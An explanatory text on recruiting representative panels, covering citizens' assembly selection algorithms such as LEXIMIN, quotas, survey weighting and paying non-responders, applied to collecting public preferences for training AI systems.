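A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected partly at random, who meet to discuss a policy question and make recommendations. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom about 2% to 5% accept. A computer program then selects a panel from these volunteers that meets quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

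Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose ten graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for four places, and the quotas require two of each. Both non-graduates are certain to get a place, while the graduates have an average chance of 20%. The panel would meet the quotas whether the program gave each graduate exactly that chance or always picked the same two.

Real assemblies often have quotas for six or seven traits at once, and it is hard to find any panel that meets them all. Older programs were designed mainly to find one, with little regard for each volunteer's chance of being on it. Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used older program on the volunteers for ten real assemblies, and in nine of them it gave some people almost no chance. In one case, 239 people had volunteered for 30 places. An equal lottery would have given each of them a 12.6% chance, but the program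 gave at least one person less than 0.1%. The people with almost no chance tended to have many traits that were common among the volunteers.

The researchers' own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, assigns each panel a probability, and draws one using those probabilities. In the assembly with 239 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 5.1%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given.

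LEXIMIN therefore makes chances as equal as the quotas allow, but only among volunteers. An organiser might invite all 10,000 people in each of groups A and B to volunteer for a panel of 40, with 20 places for each group. If 1,000 people from A and 200 from B volunteer, a volunteer from A has a 2% chance of selection and one from B has a 10% chance. The panel meets both quotas, but the 9,800 members of B who did not volunteer had no chance of joining it.

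This matters if the volunteers differ from the people who did not volunteer. In the earlier example, 80% of A and 10% of B preferred answer 1 to the political prompt. Suppose that 30% of B's volunteers prefer it. On average, 16 panel members from A and 6 from B will then prefer answer 1. That is 22 out of 40, or 55%, compared with 45% of the population.

Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about Flanigan and colleagues' article, expresses doubt that quotas compensate for unrepresentative volunteers. The example supports that doubt whenever willingness to join is related to the question the panel will discuss. But the organisers of an assembly can go back to some of the people who did not reply, whereas a public voting site has no list of people it invited.

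### Weighting the answers

Quotas adjust the mix of people before they answer, and weighting adjusts it afterwards. Prolific's HUMAINE project, for instance, used weights to match the census. With 1,000 participants from A and 200 from B, each participant from A represents 10 people and each participant from B represents 50. Multiplying their answers by these weights gives

weighted share = (800 × 10 + 20 × 50) / (1,000 × 10 + 200 × 50) = 9,000 / 20,000 = 45%

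The unweighted share was 68.3%, so weighting has recovered the true figure. The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. The formula for the effective number of contributors, which measured the imbalance among Anthropic's hired red-teamers, also works for weights:

effective number = 20,000² / (1,000 × 10² + 200 × 50²) ≈ 667

By this standard approximation, the 1,200 answers are only as precise as 667 equally weighted ones.

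Weighting also relies on the participants from each group having the same preferences as the rest of that group. If 30% of B's participants prefer answer 1, the calculation becomes

weighted share = (800 × 10 + 60 × 50) / 20,000 = 55%

Without weights, the figure would have been 71.7%, so weighting removed most of the error. But a reward model trained on the weighted data would still put the wrong answer first, with a score difference of +0.20 when it should be −0.20.

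This could happen if 6% of the people in B who prefer answer 1 took part, compared with 1.6% of those who prefer answer 2. The 1,200 answers would not show this difference in participation. The result crosses 50% once 41 of B's 200 participants prefer answer 1, only 21 more than the 20 in a representative sample.

The organiser could also weight by a trait closer to the cause, such as interest in politics. That requires knowing how common the trait is in the whole population, and census figures don't include it. Weighting by more traits also makes each category smaller, so a few people may get very large weights.

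### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The mix of groups, before people answer | Volunteers resemble the rest of their group | Slower recruitment and unequal chances of selection |
| Weighting | The mix of groups, after people answer | Participants resemble the rest of their group | Lower precision |
| Random assignment of items | People's choice of subject | People complete the items they receive | Participants have less say over the agenda |
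| Paying reluctant people | Differences between willing and unwilling people | Those who accept the money resemble those who still refuse | Money and time |

Quotas and weighting rest on nearly the same assumption, so using both does not help if that assumption is wrong. Quotas do avoid very large weights, if the organiser can find enough people. Recruiting through partners, as Crowd the Tap did with churches and schools, can help the organiser find them.

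Random assignment solves the problem in the earlier example with politics and cooking, but it doesn't correct an imbalance in who signs up. If 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B sign up for everything, every subject will have the same five-to-one imbalance. The rule for assigning items must also ignore people's past judgments, or the organiser can use the rule to steer the model, as Liu and colleagues showed.

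Only payment can bring in answers from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The organiser doesn't have to pay all of them. Of the 9,800 people in B who did not take part, 940 prefer answer 1, or 9.6%. Suppose the organiser picks 100 of the 9,800 at random and offers each of them $50, and they all accept. About ten will prefer answer 1. The estimate for the whole of B is then

(200 × 30% + 9,800 × 9.6%) / 10,000 = 10%

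which brings the overall result back to 45%. The estimate from 100 people will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, but that is accurate enough to reveal that B's volunteers were unusual. For $5,000, the organiser has learned something that no amount of weighting could show.

Some people will refuse even $50, and they may differ from those who accept. Others may take the money and answer carelessly. Comparing volunteers with people who agreed only for the $50 is still worthwhile before anyone relies on weights, because a large gap between the two groups is a clear sign that the weights will not be enough.

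### Whether a panel should mirror the population

Even a perfectly representative panel might be the wrong one to ask. A random panel of 40 has a 67% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Huang and colleagues note that the people an AI system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. If the question is how a chatbot should respond to someone who is blind, a panel of blind users will probably give more useful answers than a cross-section of the country.

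Demographic traits also predict only roughly what people think. In PRISM, for example, they explained little of the variation in which subjects people raised. Two women of the same age and education may disagree about nearly everything, so an organiser who recruits one of them to meet a quota has no reason to treat her as speaking for the other.

Making a panel match the population can also conflict with fairness. Flanigan and colleagues explain that many political theorists value selection by lot because it gives everyone an equal chance of taking part. When volunteers are unrepresentative, quotas make those chances less equal. Even a perfectly representative panel can vote for a rule that most people like but that harms a minority, so developers may need some protections that they don't put to a vote.

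None of this is a good reason to accept whoever turns up. An unrepresentative group is hard to justify when the question is about a default that affects every user, such as whether a chatbot gives its own political opinions. When a harm falls mainly on a few people, an organiser should recruit them in a higher proportion than their share of the population.

A general panel can sometimes notice such harms too. Collective Constitutional AI set no quota for people with disabilities, yet its participants proposed a principle about accessibility that Anthropic's own constitution lacked. The panel of 1,002 adults almost certainly included many disabled people, and participants could write their own statements, so they could raise accessibility without being asked about it.
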